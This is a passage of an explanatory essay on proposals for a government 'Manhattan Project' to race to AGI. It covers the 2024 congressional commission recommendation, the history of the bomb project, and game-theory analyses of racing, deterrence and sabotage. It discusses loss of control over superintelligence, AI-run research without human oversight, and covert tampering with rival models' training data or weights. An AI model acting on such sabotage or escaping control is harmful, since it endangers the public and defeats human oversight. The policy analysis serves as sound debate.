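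A company can accept the government's help with security without becoming a government project, as defence contractors do. Aschenbrenner replies that the help would have to be very invasive. Researchers would need extreme vetting, constant monitoring and a sealed workplace, and would lose some of their freedom to leave. A laboratory that accepted all this would already be close to a government project, so his reply is somewhat persuasive if the threat is as serious as he thinks.

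He also argues against leaving the world's most powerful weapon to a chief executive, who might use it to overthrow the government. Courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have long restrained the US military, and he trusts them more than a company's board. But he observes in a footnote that a chief executive planning a coup would not need employees to cooperate, because AI would have replaced most of them. AI could replace military officers too, and a government project would then lack one of the checks that make him prefer it.

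He is less confident about safety. He fears that competing companies would skip precautions, and wants a single project that could "spend some of our lead" on solving problems before it trains the next system. He isn't sure the government would be competent at this, but he thinks start-ups would be worse.

Aschenbrenner describes his main claim as a prediction that the project is inevitable in some form. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a reply to his essays, suggests that AGI may be an input to thousands of products, as electricity is. In that case a government could keep its military applications secret without controlling the whole AI industry. Most military technology works this way, and the bomb was an exception. As of late 2026 the leading laboratories were still separate private companies, but that doesn't refute Aschenbrenner, whose timeline runs to 2028. He also has money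 at stake, because after writing the essays he founded an investment fund that bets on AI.

### The commission's first recommendation

Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000, and the leaders of both parties choose its 12 members. On 19 November 2024 the commission sent Congress 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress*, which the members had approved unanimously. The first was that Congress establish and fund a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI.

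The commissioners defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than" humans in every cognitive domain that would also "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". These are different goals, because a system that equals an ordinary person at everything would meet the first but not the second. The second is closer to what Aschenbrenner calls superintelligence. A contractor could not tell from this definition when the work was finished. MeriTalk quoted the last phrase with "usurp" in place of "surpass", so the commissioners seem to have corrected that word after publication, but they kept both goals in the definition.

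They named two measures. One was broad multiyear contracting authority, with funding, for "leading artificial intelligence, cloud, and data center companies and others". Congress usually funds programmes a year at a time, so a company that builds a data centre for the government may lose its customer in the next budget. Under a multiyear contract, an agency commits to buy for several years and typically owes the supplier a cancellation payment if it stops early. This reduces the company's risk in building and makes it harder for a later Congress to reverse the decision.

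The other was a DX rating. Under the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, which is based on the Defense Production Act of 1950, a supplier generally has to accept a rated government order and fill it before unrated ones. It must also pass the rating on to its own suppliers. Most military orders have the lower rating, DO. A DX order takes priority over those too, and the Pentagon reserves the DX rating for a few programmes, such as missile submarines.

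Suppose Nvidia has promised a cloud company 100,000 chips in March, and the government places a DX order for 60,000. The government gets its 60,000, and the cloud company gets 40,000 and waits for the rest. The government still has to pay and cannot seize anything. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later advised the White House on AI, pointed out in his newsletter Hyperdimensional that such orders could also cover electrical transformers and computing time in existing data centres. He thought the power came close to government command over every resource the project might need.

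American companies design the best AI chips, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost all of them, as the commissioners noted elsewhere in the report. The government can therefore use a DX rating to decide who receives the chips Nvidia has, but not to compel a factory in Taiwan to make more.

The commissioners gave few other details. They did not propose a budget, name an agency or set any conditions for keeping the system under control. Ball asked who would choose between the laboratories' different technical approaches, whether their many foreign researchers could take part, and whether the military would release the result to the public. He also asked how the government would merge the largest AI companies while pursuing antitrust cases against some of them.

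### What the commissioners knew about China

On the day the commission published its report, commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI" (Martina and Tong, 2024). The report gives little support for this. Ball found no mention of AGI or the Manhattan Project in its nearly 800 pages except in the recommendation itself, and suspected that some commissioners had inserted the idea to see how people would react.

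Part of *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a long chapter by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, covers Chinese AI. It describes a government that had called for leadership in AI by 2030, had put roughly $150 billion or more into semiconductors since 2014, and wanted AI for drones and military decision-making. Huawei was developing chips and software to replace Nvidia's. But the commissioners judged that the United States led in advanced chips, computing power and models. Chinese manufacturers were about five years behind in mass-producing the best chips, and the chairman of Alibaba, one of China's main AI developers, put Chinese AI companies at least two years behind. Censorship also burdened developers, who had to prepare tens of thousands of test questions to show that their chatbots gave acceptable answers.

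All this is evidence that China wanted to lead and was investing heavily, which is a reasonable cause for concern, but it doesn't show that China had a programme to build AGI. The commissioners wrote that the first country to master some technologies would tip the balance of power, but they never explained why AGI was one of them. They could have argued that a country only two years behind might overtake the leader, and that the first to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage.

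Commissioner Michael Kuiken gave a fuller explanation in a February 2025 interview for Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025). He said he had put the idea to his colleagues and told them to assume that China could surprise them at any time, rather than wait for the intelligence agencies to announce that China was further ahead than anyone had thought. This sounded prescient because the Chinese company DeepSeek had just released R1, a model close to the best American ones. In May, he told an audience that he assumed China's best work was "behind the curtain", according to The Washington Times (2025).

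Intelligence agencies can underestimate a rival. In 1949 American analysts thought the first Soviet atomic test was probably still several years away, but it took place that August. They can also overestimate one. In the late 1950s American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, but by 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the Soviets had only a few intercontinental missiles. Kuiken's assumption is a sensible basis for spending more on intelligence and preparing to move quickly. But it is a seriously flawed basis for a race, because no finding about China could count against it. Even evidence that China was behind would be taken to mean that its best work was hidden.

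Some of the best evidence against the assumption has come from the commission's own staff. In *Two Loops*, Luong (2026) described a Chinese strategy of spreading cheap, openly available models through factories, logistics and robotics, then using the resulting data to improve them. The Chinese phrase for "general AI" refers to broadly capable systems and does not imply human-level intelligence. On this account, China is trying to lead through adoption, without relying on a single breakthrough. Luong left open whether the Chinese government prefers this approach or has adopted it because American export controls limit its supply of chips. If the limited supply is the reason, China's strategy could change if that supply changes.

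Helberg also attracted attention for his other job, as a senior adviser to Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI software to the Pentagon. In the spring of 2024 he was organising a Washington conference at which Karp and more than 100 other technology executives and investors would press for a harder line on Chinese AI, according to NYU's *A.I. Leaders Press Advantage With Congress as China Tensions Rise* (2024). Palantir had also pushed for a larger Pentagon AI budget, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

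Palantir could plausibly have gained from the programme, so readers had good reason to want to know about the connection. But the connection doesn't explain the recommendation very well. Kuiken, whom the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer had appointed, says that the idea was his, and ten other commissioners also voted for the report. Kuiken now sits on an advisory council at Anthropic, according to the Hoover Institution, but the company announced that council only in August 2025. The thin evidence for the recommendation is a problem whether or not any commissioner had worked for a technology company.

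### The project of 1942 to 1946

The American bomb programme began slowly. Albert Einstein signed a letter of warning to President Roosevelt in 1939, and the physicist Enrico Fermi then got $6,000 for his experiments. The effort became urgent only after British scientists concluded in 1941 that a bomb was feasible. The Army created the Manhattan District in August 1942 and put Brigadier General Leslie Groves in charge that September.

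One of Groves's first requests was for an AAA priority rating, the highest available. In his memoir *Now It Can Be Told* (1962), he writes that the head of the War Production Board refused until Groves threatened to tell the president that the project would have to be abandoned. The DX rating in the commissioners' proposal descends directly from the AAA rating.

By the time a civilian agency took over at the start of 1947, the project had cost about $2.2 billion, or very roughly $35 billion in today's money. Well over 100,000 people worked on it at its peak in 1944, and because turnover was high, several times that number worked on it over the course of the war. Most of the money went into factories. Los Alamos, where J. Robert Oppenheimer's scientists designed the bombs, accounted for about 4 percent of the spending.

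The factories were so expensive partly because nobody knew which method would work. A bomb needed either uranium-235, which makes up less than 1 percent of natural uranium, or plutonium, which reactors produce. Groves paid for three methods of separating uranium-235, and for the reactors, all at once. None of the separation methods performed well enough alone, so in 1945 engineers fed the output of one plant into the next. Los Alamos also hedged. When its scientists learned in 1944 that plutonium would not work in their simplest design, they reorganised the laboratory around a much harder one, in which explosives crush a ball of plutonium.

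Companies built and ran most of the plants. DuPont built the plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington state, for its costs and a fee of one dollar, and Union Carbide and Tennessee Eastman operated uranium plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee. But the government owned the sites and everything they produced. It also bought up uranium ore from the Belgian Congo and lent the project about 14,000 tons of Treasury silver for electromagnets because copper was scarce.

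Groves told people only what they needed to know for their jobs. A handful of congressional leaders learned of the project in 1944, and Harry Truman got his first full briefing after he became president. The secrecy worked against Germany and Japan but not against the Soviet Union, an ally at the time, which had several spies inside the project. One of them, the physicist Klaus Fuchs, gave the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and their first bomb, in 1949, was a close copy.

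Project scientists also had to consider whether a bomb might destroy the world. In 1942 Edward Teller raised the possibility that the heat of a nuclear explosion could start a fusion reaction in the nitrogen of the air that would spread around the planet. Hans Bethe soon found reasons to think this impossible. The reaction could spread only if fusion released energy faster than the hot gas lost it as radiation, and calculations showed that the losses would be larger at any temperature a bomb could plausibly produce. Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote up the argument in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (1946), a year after the first test. They still recommended further work, because the argument was complicated and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

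Many of the scientists had joined because they feared a German bomb. Two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, had discovered fission in 1938, and the German physicist Werner Heisenberg was among the best theorists in the world. But the German army had given up on a bomb as a wartime weapon by 1942, and Heisenberg's colleagues never got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction. Allied investigators found papers in Strasbourg in November 1944 that made this fairly clear, but Groves's project continued at full speed. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos around the end of that year after learning that Germany was not building a bomb, and almost no one followed him.

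Others objected from inside the project. In June 1945 a committee of Chicago scientists under James Franck warned that a surprise attack on Japan would set off an arms race, and proposed demonstrating the bomb first in an uninhabited place. Oppenheimer, Fermi and two other scientific advisers replied that they saw no acceptable alternative to military use. In July Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues signed a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender on publicly stated terms. The petition passed through Groves's office, and Truman probably never saw it.

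### How well the comparison holds

Groves's staff had a defined product, a bomb, and they tested whether it would explode in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945. AGI has no comparable test, and the commission's own definition sets two different standards. Ball has a more basic objection. He thinks AGI may resemble electricity or the computer, which every modern army depends on without regarding its main weapons as "electrical", and it would have been odd to propose a Manhattan Project for electricity. A government could ask for a narrower, more specific product, such as a system that finds software flaws faster than any human team. Engineers could test that, but it would no longer be a project to build AGI.

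The science of the bomb was better understood than that of AGI, though less settled than people tend to remember. When Groves took over, nobody had run a reactor or seen more than a speck of plutonium, but physicists knew why a bomb should work and could estimate roughly how much material it needed. AI researchers have scaling laws, regularities observed in past models that predict how much a model's errors in predicting text will fall as developers add data and computing power. These laws don't predict when a model will be able to run a laboratory or plan a military campaign. The physicists weren't certain whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere, but they had Bethe's calculation, which others could check for mistakes. Nobody has a similar calculation for the danger that people could lose control of a superintelligent system.

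The proposals differ most from the original Manhattan Project in who controls the resources. In 1942 there was no private market for enriched uranium, so the government could create the industry and own it from the start. AI companies already own the chips, the data centres and the models, and they compete for the researchers. Congress could give the Pentagon a great deal of power over these resources, but the government would have to take them from businesses with hundreds of millions of customers.

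The comparison with the Manhattan Project is better than its critics allow on the existence of a rival. China has several laboratories close to the American frontier, which makes it a much more capable competitor in AI than Germany was in nuclear weapons, though it is uncertain whether China is in the same race. American leaders had good reason to fear a German bomb in 1942, but they were wrong. By the time they learned this, the project had its own momentum, and they didn't slow down. The Soviet Union, which they had not been racing, later copied their work, partly by stealing from them.

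Using the bomb also completed the original project's task. Japan surrendered within days of the attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, although historians still argue about how much the bombs contributed compared with the Soviet declaration of war. A superintelligent system would have no such single use, unless it gave its owner an advantage that no one else could overcome. Aschenbrenner thinks that even a lead of months might be decisive. Without such an advantage, the leader would have to stay ahead year after year. This happened with nuclear weapons too, as the American monopoly lasted four years and the arms race about four decades.

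### The scale in numbers

The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each cost about 0.4 percent of US gross domestic product (GDP) in their most expensive years. Aschenbrenner put the same share of GDP at about $100 billion, a figure that The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* repeats. With GDP now a little above $31 trillion, 0.4 percent is closer to $125 billion.

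Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). Luong cites estimates that the same companies spent at least $350 billion in 2025, while China's main cloud providers spent less than $40 billion. Another estimate put Chinese spending as high as $98 billion.

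| Spending | Amount in today's dollars | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, whole cost | about $35 billion | (spread over several years) |
| Manhattan Project, peak year at the same share of GDP | about $125 billion | 0.4% |
| Four companies' planned capital spending, 2026 | about $725 billion | about 2.3% |

The four companies therefore planned to spend nearly six times what the United States would spend in a year at the Manhattan Project's peak rate. At that pace, they would spend the project's entire inflation-adjusted cost in less than three weeks. The comparison somewhat overstates their combined effort on American AI, because some of the money buys warehouses and ordinary cloud servers, some is for sites abroad, and the companies are competing with each other. Even so, a lack of money is clearly not holding American AI back.

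A national project could concentrate resources that are now scattered. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, estimated in 2025 that such a project could complete a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations by the end of 2027. That would be roughly 10,000 times the size of the run that produced GPT-4 in 2023, and about two years ahead of the existing trend. Epoch assumed a budget of about 0.8 percent of GDP, or some $244 billion a year, and a government able to gather the necessary chips and electricity in one project. Luong gives 5 × 10²⁶ operations for xAI's Grok 4, the largest run in her comparison of 2025 models, so the national project's run would be about 400 times as large.

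The companies' planned spending is already about three times the budget Epoch AI assumed, so most of the two-year gain would have to come from the government's power to put all its resources into a single model. Groves paid for several methods at once while he was unsure what would work, which is nearly the opposite approach. A merged laboratory that devoted its chips to one run would depend on its leaders having already chosen the right method. It would also give spies a single target, even though security is the project's best justification.

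### Urgency without the copy, and other models

Defenders of the comparison say that critics take it too literally. To them, the name stands for urgency, a clear national priority, and someone with enough authority to clear obstacles. Kuiken said the project would have to consist of contracts with AI companies, and told Axios that the space race and the Manhattan Project had both worked through contracts with industry. This is a fair reading of the Manhattan Project's history, since DuPont and Union Carbide did much of the work. The government can also offer things that the companies cannot easily buy, such as counterintelligence, faster permits for power plants, and secure sites.

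The looser reading is easier to defend, but it involves a much smaller effort. A government can speed up permits and help laboratories keep out spies without racing to acquire AGI, and neither task needs a DX rating. The name "Manhattan Project" also implies features that people who use it may not intend. Groves kept the project secret from Congress, cut scientists off from each other, and was in a position to delay a petition from those who objected. The looser reading has still been influential. When the administration launched the Genesis Mission, a federal programme for AI in science, in November 2025, it compared the programme's urgency to that of the Manhattan Project.

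In May 2023 the economist Samuel Hammond had called in Politico for a Manhattan Project for AI safety, which would bring researchers and companies together to learn how to control advanced systems. Like the original, it would have the government pay for something that the market undersupplies, whereas the commissioners proposed to fund work on which companies were already spending hundreds of billions of dollars.

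The Apollo program is a model for a more open national project. NASA was a civilian agency, Congress voted on its budget in public every year, and the world could see whether astronauts had reached the moon. In June 2023 the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li asked President Biden for a "moonshot" investment in AI, including a national store of computing power and data for university researchers. Her proposal would let more people study advanced AI, whereas Aschenbrenner would move a few hundred researchers to a secure site. Li's proposal would do little to stop a foreign state from stealing a company's model weights. Apollo also had a clear end point, which AGI would still lack under this model.

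CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is the usual model for an international AI project. European governments founded it in 1954 under a convention that says it shall have "no concern with work for military requirements" and must publish its results. The psychologist Gary Marcus suggested something like it for AI in 2017. In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said she wanted to repeat CERN's success with large shared computing centres and promised €20 billion for them. A CERN for AI could give researchers outside the biggest companies access to powerful models and reduce each country's fear that the others were working in secret.

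In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a stricter version, a Multinational AGI Consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI. Its member states would ban such work everywhere else. This would end the race if it worked, but the United States and China would both have to join and accept inspection. CERN did not face this difficulty because no government expected its discoveries to help win a war.

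Aschenbrenner also wants the United States to pool its efforts with close allies, as it did with Britain under the secret Quebec Agreement of 1943. The United States would then offer other countries a share of the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects and accepted safety rules. He models this offer on Atoms for Peace, the programme under which the Eisenhower administration shared civilian nuclear technology. That programme began in 1953, four years after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb.

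## 2025: the argument over racing to superintelligence

During 2025, philosophers, economists and strategists examined the case for reaching superintelligence first, which the commissioners had not spelled out. Many granted that superintelligence might be possible soon and asked whether a country that cared only about its own security should try to build it before anyone else.

### The case for racing

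The argument for racing has four premises: superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage over every other country, a rival will try to build it, a country with a lead can use part of that lead to work on safety, and whoever builds it first will set the terms for everyone else.

If all four are true, someone else will build superintelligence even if the United States holds back, and they may be less careful and less democratic. Some of the best-known advocates of racing believe this and are frightened of the technology themselves.

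*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the case for racing, with some further support, before arguing against it. AGI, defined in the paper as AI at least as good as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain, could cure diseases and raise incomes, so delaying it would postpone these benefits. Safety researchers may need advanced models both to study and to help with the research, in which case slowing AI development would slow safety work too. Once AI systems do AI research themselves, a small lead could also grow very quickly.

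On this view, they say, the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. In their example, each country scores 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a country that races alone scores 4 and the other scores 0. Each country scores higher by racing, whatever the other does (4 rather than 3 if the other holds back, 2 rather than 0 if it races), so both race and end up worse off than if neither had.

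To give the United States a decisive advantage, superintelligence would have to defeat nuclear deterrence, because a country that can still destroy several American cities is hard to dictate to. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) lists some ways it might do so, such as sensors that reveal submarines, software that finds every mobile launcher, or missile defences good enough to stop a retaliatory strike. Nobody has shown that any of these is achievable, though it would be rash to rule them all out. The advantage would also have to come quickly, because rivals can copy or match gradual progress.

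Whether China races to superintelligence depends partly on the United States, since an announced American race gives Beijing a reason to start its own. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing might be justified against an opponent who is certain to race, but they deny that China is certain to do so.

The premise about safety is plausible but incomplete. A laboratory with a year's lead could take six months for testing and still be ahead, which a laboratory with a week's lead could not do. But the lead helps safety only if someone decides to use it for testing, and a government that has justified an enormous project by the danger of coming second will find it hard to stop while in front.

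The winner can set the terms only if it can control what it has built. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre calls this the unstated assumption behind the race, and he thinks it is false. Even if control is possible, the argument for racing has a gap, because a country that loses control of its own superintelligence gains nothing from building it first.

### The Manhattan Trap

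*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), which appeared online in January 2025, is the best-known attack on the case for racing. It accepts two assumptions that advocates of racing need and examines what else follows from them. The first is that superintelligence gives the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. The second is that governments are well informed, fairly rational and mainly concerned with survival.

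Katzke and Futerman first warn that a race could lead to war. A Chinese government that understood the stakes would see an American superintelligence project as a threat to its nuclear deterrent, and so to its survival. It might attack data centres and chip factories before the project was complete, with cyberattacks, conventional weapons or conceivably tactical nuclear weapons, and hope that Washington would not respond with all-out nuclear war. Katzke and Futerman cite a 2024 war game in which the countries that were falling behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

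They see three ways for the United States to avoid this, and each undermines the case for racing:

- China might not realise what superintelligence could do. But then China isn't racing, and the United States has no need to.
- The project might stay secret. But it would need huge data centres, a great deal of electricity and many well-known researchers, all of which are hard to hide.
- China might hold off because it expected to win. But then the race would be so close that nobody had a lead to spend on safety.

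Chinese spies who got into the project would let China keep up with it cheaply, but keeping them out would give China more reason to use force.

Even if the project survives all this, its leaders must still control the system it builds. Katzke and Futerman argue that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage, losing control of it is both more likely and more dangerous, though they don't estimate the probability. A system that could overpower every army in the world could also overpower its owner's. For the advantage to be decisive, the system's abilities must grow too fast for rivals to catch up, which leaves engineers very little time to develop and test methods of control.

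If the project's leaders keep control, a handful of people will hold a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country as well. An elected government might keep them in check, but it would have to do so with a system built quickly, in secret and without public debate. This outcome is hard to reconcile with the aim of many advocates, who want the United States to win in order to protect liberal democracy.

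The argument about control is the strongest part because it relies on almost nothing that advocates of racing don't already believe. The argument about war is weaker. The United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but decided against it, and it also let the Soviet Union build a bomb. Israel and the United States have bombed nuclear sites in the Middle East, but the countries they bombed had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Attacking American data centres would be much riskier. Advocates can reasonably say that China would probably protest, spy and speed up its own work instead. But that would still leave the United States in a close race, which is bad for safety.

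Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if the other does. In their illustration, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a government should hold back if it sees more than about an 11 percent chance that its rival will too, so even poor verification would be enough.

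That result depends heavily on valuing racing alone at 2. If it were worth 9, a government would need to be more than 50 percent confident. Katzke and Futerman emphasise how much better restraint is than a mutual race, but the temptation to cheat matters at least as much, and people who believe in decisive advantage think that temptation is very large. They also give an example in which racing is rational. The United States puts the risk of losing control at 10 percent, but thinks that if it holds back there is a 20 percent chance of China building superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control, so it races. They hope an agreement would lower the 20 percent.

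Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could check such an agreement. They cite the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who found that arms control is easiest when a technology's military form can be distinguished from its civilian one and is not closely integrated into the rest of the economy. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet both conditions because it would need the largest data centres. Their argument was more convincing when they could picture a separate government project. The companies closest to the frontier train their best models in order to sell them, so an inspector who found an enormous training run would have to work out whether it was intended to produce superintelligence or the company's next commercial model.

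### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published their strategy in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group. Schmidt had chaired the National Security Commission on AI, and Wang was then running Scale AI, a company that prepares training data and has worked for the Pentagon. They too expect a rival to attack any project that seems close to dominance, but they think the threat of attack could keep the peace.

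*Superintelligence Strategy* rejects a Manhattan Project for AI mainly because it would be an obvious target. The paper describes such a project as a compound in the American desert, visible to satellites and staffed by top researchers, many of them Chinese nationals. It argues that China would not wait for the Americans either to succeed and dictate terms or to lose control of the system and endanger everyone. The paper also rejects a voluntary moratorium, because nobody could verify it and armed forces want some of the capabilities it would forbid. It rejects a hands-off policy because that would let terrorists and hostile states get hold of dangerous models.

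They call their alternative Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. Each great power knows that its rivals can sabotage a bid for AI dominance, so none makes one. They describe a ladder of actions that a worried government might take:

1. *Espionage.* Spies read the developers' messages and learn what they are building.
2. *Covert sabotage.* Insiders or hackers tamper with training data, model weights or chips, so that a model turns out worse than expected. Training often goes wrong anyway, so the developers may not realise that anyone attacked them.
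3. *Open cyberattack.* Hackers shut down the cooling or power of a data centre.
4. *Physical attack.* Missiles or saboteurs destroy data centres or the power plants that supply them.
5. *Wider hostilities.* The government threatens or attacks targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a developer can't easily protect its project by building underground. They estimate that a data centre deep underground would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and bring the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars, and insiders and hackers could still reach it. They say this mutual vulnerability already exists, and they want governments to preserve it, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1972 when they agreed to limit missile defences. Governments would tell each other which actions would provoke which responses, build big data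 centres away from cities, and let inspectors confirm that most of them only run everyday services. The inspectors might be AI systems that report whether a site is following the rules and reveal nothing else. Hendrycks and colleagues want the standoff to allow time for better verification and don't intend it to last for decades.

One objection is that a government may not see a dangerous project in time. Satellites can photograph a data centre but can't detect the calculations inside it or a better algorithm. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, point out that security would have to be good enough to keep out terrorists but poor enough for rival states to watch and sabotage one another's work. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects superintelligence to cause human extinction by default and wants an international halt. Hendrycks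 and colleagues reply, in effect, that spying on AI companies is easy, because an unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough at most of them. They also note that any rival could disable a project merely because it believes the project is too risky. That makes the deterrent stronger, but a government could also attack a harmless project by mistake.

It is also hard to set a red line for AI, because it improves by degrees, whereas a missile launch is a single event. *Superintelligence Strategy* comes closest to setting one with what it calls an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. The paper considers loss of control highly likely if people start one at full speed. But companies hand research over to AI a little at a time. A government may start a war over an ordinary product if it strikes when AI does half the work, but may be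 too late if it waits until AI does all of it. Defenders of MAIM can say that nuclear powers have lived with vague red lines for decades, and that the threat of sabotage gives countries a reason to negotiate clearer ones. Both points are fair, but they leave open what governments should do until the negotiators agree.

The most serious worry is escalation. Nuclear deterrence relies on threats to strike back, so peace lasts if nobody strikes first, but under MAIM a government may have to strike first to carry out its threat. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that most of the available steps are non-violent and that physical attacks are probably unnecessary. That is true only while hackers can get into the rival's project. A government that took superintelligence seriously would improve its project's cybersecurity as fast as it could, and every improvement would leave its rival more dependent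 on missiles. Sabotage also tends to delay a programme without ending it. Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges around 2010 and that Hendrycks and colleagues cite as a precedent, set Iran back by perhaps a year or two.

MAIM is more persuasive as a warning than as a plan, because it gives any government considering a crash project good reason to expect sabotage but much less reason to expect the sabotage to stay limited. Barnett and Scher rate the danger of war as high under both MAIM and an American national project, but they think MAIM carries less risk of losing control of AI because it would slow everyone down. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a game-theory paper for RAND, Root (2026) also finds that the United States and China would end up sabotaging each other, although both economies would grow most if they cooperated.

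### How a race can make everyone less careful

Most formal work on the subject goes back to *Racing to the Precipice*, a short paper by three Oxford researchers (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). It models several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Only the winner's precautions affect this risk, because the other teams never finish.

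A team that wins safely gets a payoff of 1, and a disaster gives everyone 0. If another team wins safely, the losers get 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins safely if e is 0, but considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose all teams know each other's capabilities, and the best team leads the second by a margin Δ. To overtake a leader whose safety level is s, the second team must cut its safety to s − Δ, which is also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e), where e is the level of enmity between the teams. The two payoffs are equal when s = Δ/e. The leader cuts its safety to that level, because it would lose if it kept any more. With full enmity (e = 1) and a margin of 0.3, the leader wins with a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70 percent chance of disaster.

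This gives some support to the case for racing, and to efforts to slow a rival, because a bigger lead makes the winner safer. But it also shows that a small lead helps little when the rivals are enemies.

Things change if the teams know less. If nobody knows even their own capability, each team can only guess how much a small cut in safety would improve its chances, and it usually isn't worth much. All the teams then choose s = µ/(en), or full safety if that comes to more than 1, where n is the number of teams and µ is the highest capability a team could have. In a third version each team knows its own capability but not the others', and only the weaker teams gamble. With µ set at 2, so that skill matters more than recklessness, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

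| What the teams know | Two teams, full enmity | Two teams, half enmity | Five teams, full enmity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 23% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information raised the danger. A team that knows its rival is just behind has a more precise reason to cut corners than a team that doesn't know. When enmity and µ are both low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than to know only their own, but ignorance is never more dangerous than either.

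This finding conflicts only partly with MAIM and arms control, which both depend on countries watching each other. Teams in the model cannot stop a rival or make a deal with one, so they can use information only to decide how much risk to take. An inspector's report that the other side has stopped is a different kind of information from a spy's report that it is three weeks behind. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy makes agreements harder to reach. For a government already committed to a race, though, good intelligence about a close rival could make its own project more dangerous.

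### An example with invented numbers

The following illustration shows how the premises interact. Its numbers are made up. Winning safely is worth 1 to a country, a rival's safe win is worth v, and a disaster is worth 0. If w is the country's chance of coming first and d is the chance of disaster, the expected value is

(1 − d)(w + (1 − w)v)

If both countries hold back, each has an even chance of coming first and the risk of disaster is 10 percent. If one races, its chance of coming first rises to 70 percent, but the risk of disaster doubles to 20 percent.

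- Holding back: 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.5v) = 0.45 + 0.45v
- Racing alone: 0.8 × (0.7 + 0.3v) = 0.56 + 0.24v

Racing is better than holding back only if v, the value a government places on a Chinese victory relative to its own, is below about 0.52. A government that thinks a Chinese victory would mean subjugation, with v near 0, should race.

Now suppose the rival notices and speeds up too. The chance of winning falls back to 0.5 but the risk stays at 0.2, so the value is 0.4 + 0.4v. That is worse than mutual restraint at every v from 0 to 1, because the risk has doubled and neither country is more likely to win.

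Stopping alone doesn't help a country either. If it holds back while its rival races, it has a 30 percent chance of coming first and still faces the 20 percent risk, which gives 0.24 + 0.56v. Unless v is 1, that is worse than if both race. So if v is below 0.52, the two countries are in the prisoner's dilemma that advocates of racing describe, and if it is above 0.52, they are in Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma. Much of the dispute between Katzke and Futerman and the advocates of racing is therefore about how bad it would be to lose.

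Advocates can also challenge the risk figures. If racing raises the chance of disaster only from 10 to 12 percent, it is the better choice for any v below about 0.89. Critics can object that giving disaster a value of 0 treats human extinction as no worse than the worst possible victory by a rival. If disaster is worth less than about −1.1, holding back is better than racing alone even for a government that sets v at 0.

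### Newer models

Researchers in 2025 and 2026 disagreed most about whether a big enough danger would stop a race. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, found that it could. Once the harm from a misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first, mutual restraint becomes stable because neither country gains by breaking it.

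The finance researcher David Tan came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025). He considers two players who are already racing and must decide when to deploy an AGI that surpasses humans. In simplified form, a player that deploys first can expect (1 − d)V − dD, where d is the probability of a disaster, D is the harm it would do, and V is the prize. A player that waits while its rival deploys can expect (1 − d)S − dD, where S is whatever is left for second place. Both players suffer the disaster equally, so dD is the same in both expressions and doesn't affect the choice. The player deploys because V is larger than S.

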